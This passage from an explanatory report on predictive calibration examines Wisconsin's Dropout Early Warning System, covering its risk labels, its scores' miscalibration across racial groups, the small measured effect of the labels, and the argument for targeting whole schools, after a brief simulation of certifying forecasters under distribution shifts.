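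Preciado's method identifies the extra tests needed for a given family of such changes. In a simulation with 240 situations and three kinds of change, it needed three extra tests, and two of them removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error. With 100,000 new episodes, Preciado could certify that both corrected forecasters predicted the average cost to within 0.04 over a whole range of changes in starting speeds. The original forecaster failed for every change in the range. These certificates hold only if the chance of each wind in a given situation stays the same.

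### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A good forecast is also useful only if someone can act on it. A commenter on Hullman's post cites a hospital trial in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3, with a very slight reduction in deaths. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, this report's opening example, had a similar difficulty. It ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each pupil, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

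Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the system's scores with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. The score is an estimated probability of graduating on time. To turn it into a label, the system allowed a margin of error, about 3 percentage points for most pupils, on either side of the score. Pupils were at high risk if this whole range lay below 78.5%, at low risk if it lay above, and at moderate risk otherwise:

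| Risk label | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | below 75.5% | 11% | under 70% |
| Moderate | 75.5% to 81.5% | 6% | 83% |
| Low | above 81.5% | 83% | nearly 97% |

Derr and colleagues treat the labels as calibrated because they put the three groups in the right order. If each label means that the group's graduation rate lies in the range of scores shown, the high and low labels are correct. The moderate label is wrong by a small margin, because its group's rate of 83% falls in the low-risk range.

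The scores themselves are much too low. Among White pupils with a score of about 35%, roughly 80% graduated on time. A school that used the score to plan for 100 such pupils would expect about 65 not to graduate on time, but the actual number would be about 20. The scores are therefore a poor basis for a budget, even where the labels identify the right group to help.

Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign for ranking, since pupils with higher scores do graduate more often. But the ranking is unreliable across groups. Non-White pupils who graduated 80% of the time had scores of about 60%, while White pupils with the same graduation rate had lower scores. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils at the same risk. Both would have the high-risk label, so the label alone wouldn't reveal the problem.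 The gap appears at all scores, so some non-White pupils just above a cut-off were probably at greater risk than White pupils just below it.

The scores were more accurate for non-White pupils but exaggerated White pupils' need for help, which put non-White pupils at a disadvantage. Perdomo and colleagues recommend correcting the scores within groups, and cite the original work on multicalibration. After such a correction, both kinds of pupil in the example would score 80% and have the same place in the queue.

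Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just on either side of each cut-off, who were nearly alike except for their label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but both intervals include zero, so they may also have had no effect. Even the larger estimate is far too small to explain why 80% of pupils with a score of 35% graduated.

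The state education department advised schools to begin with high-risk pupils. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. We therefore can't tell whether the schools' measures didn't work or whether many pupils received no extra help.

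Better individual scores might not have changed much. Perdomo and colleagues found that once they knew a pupil's school and district, personal details such as test scores improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. If extra help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, a programme only has to find such pupils, and choosing whole schools does this about as well as scoring each child. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that choosing schools would also be a much more actionable way to raise graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues caution that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are and may not hold in a place like New York City.
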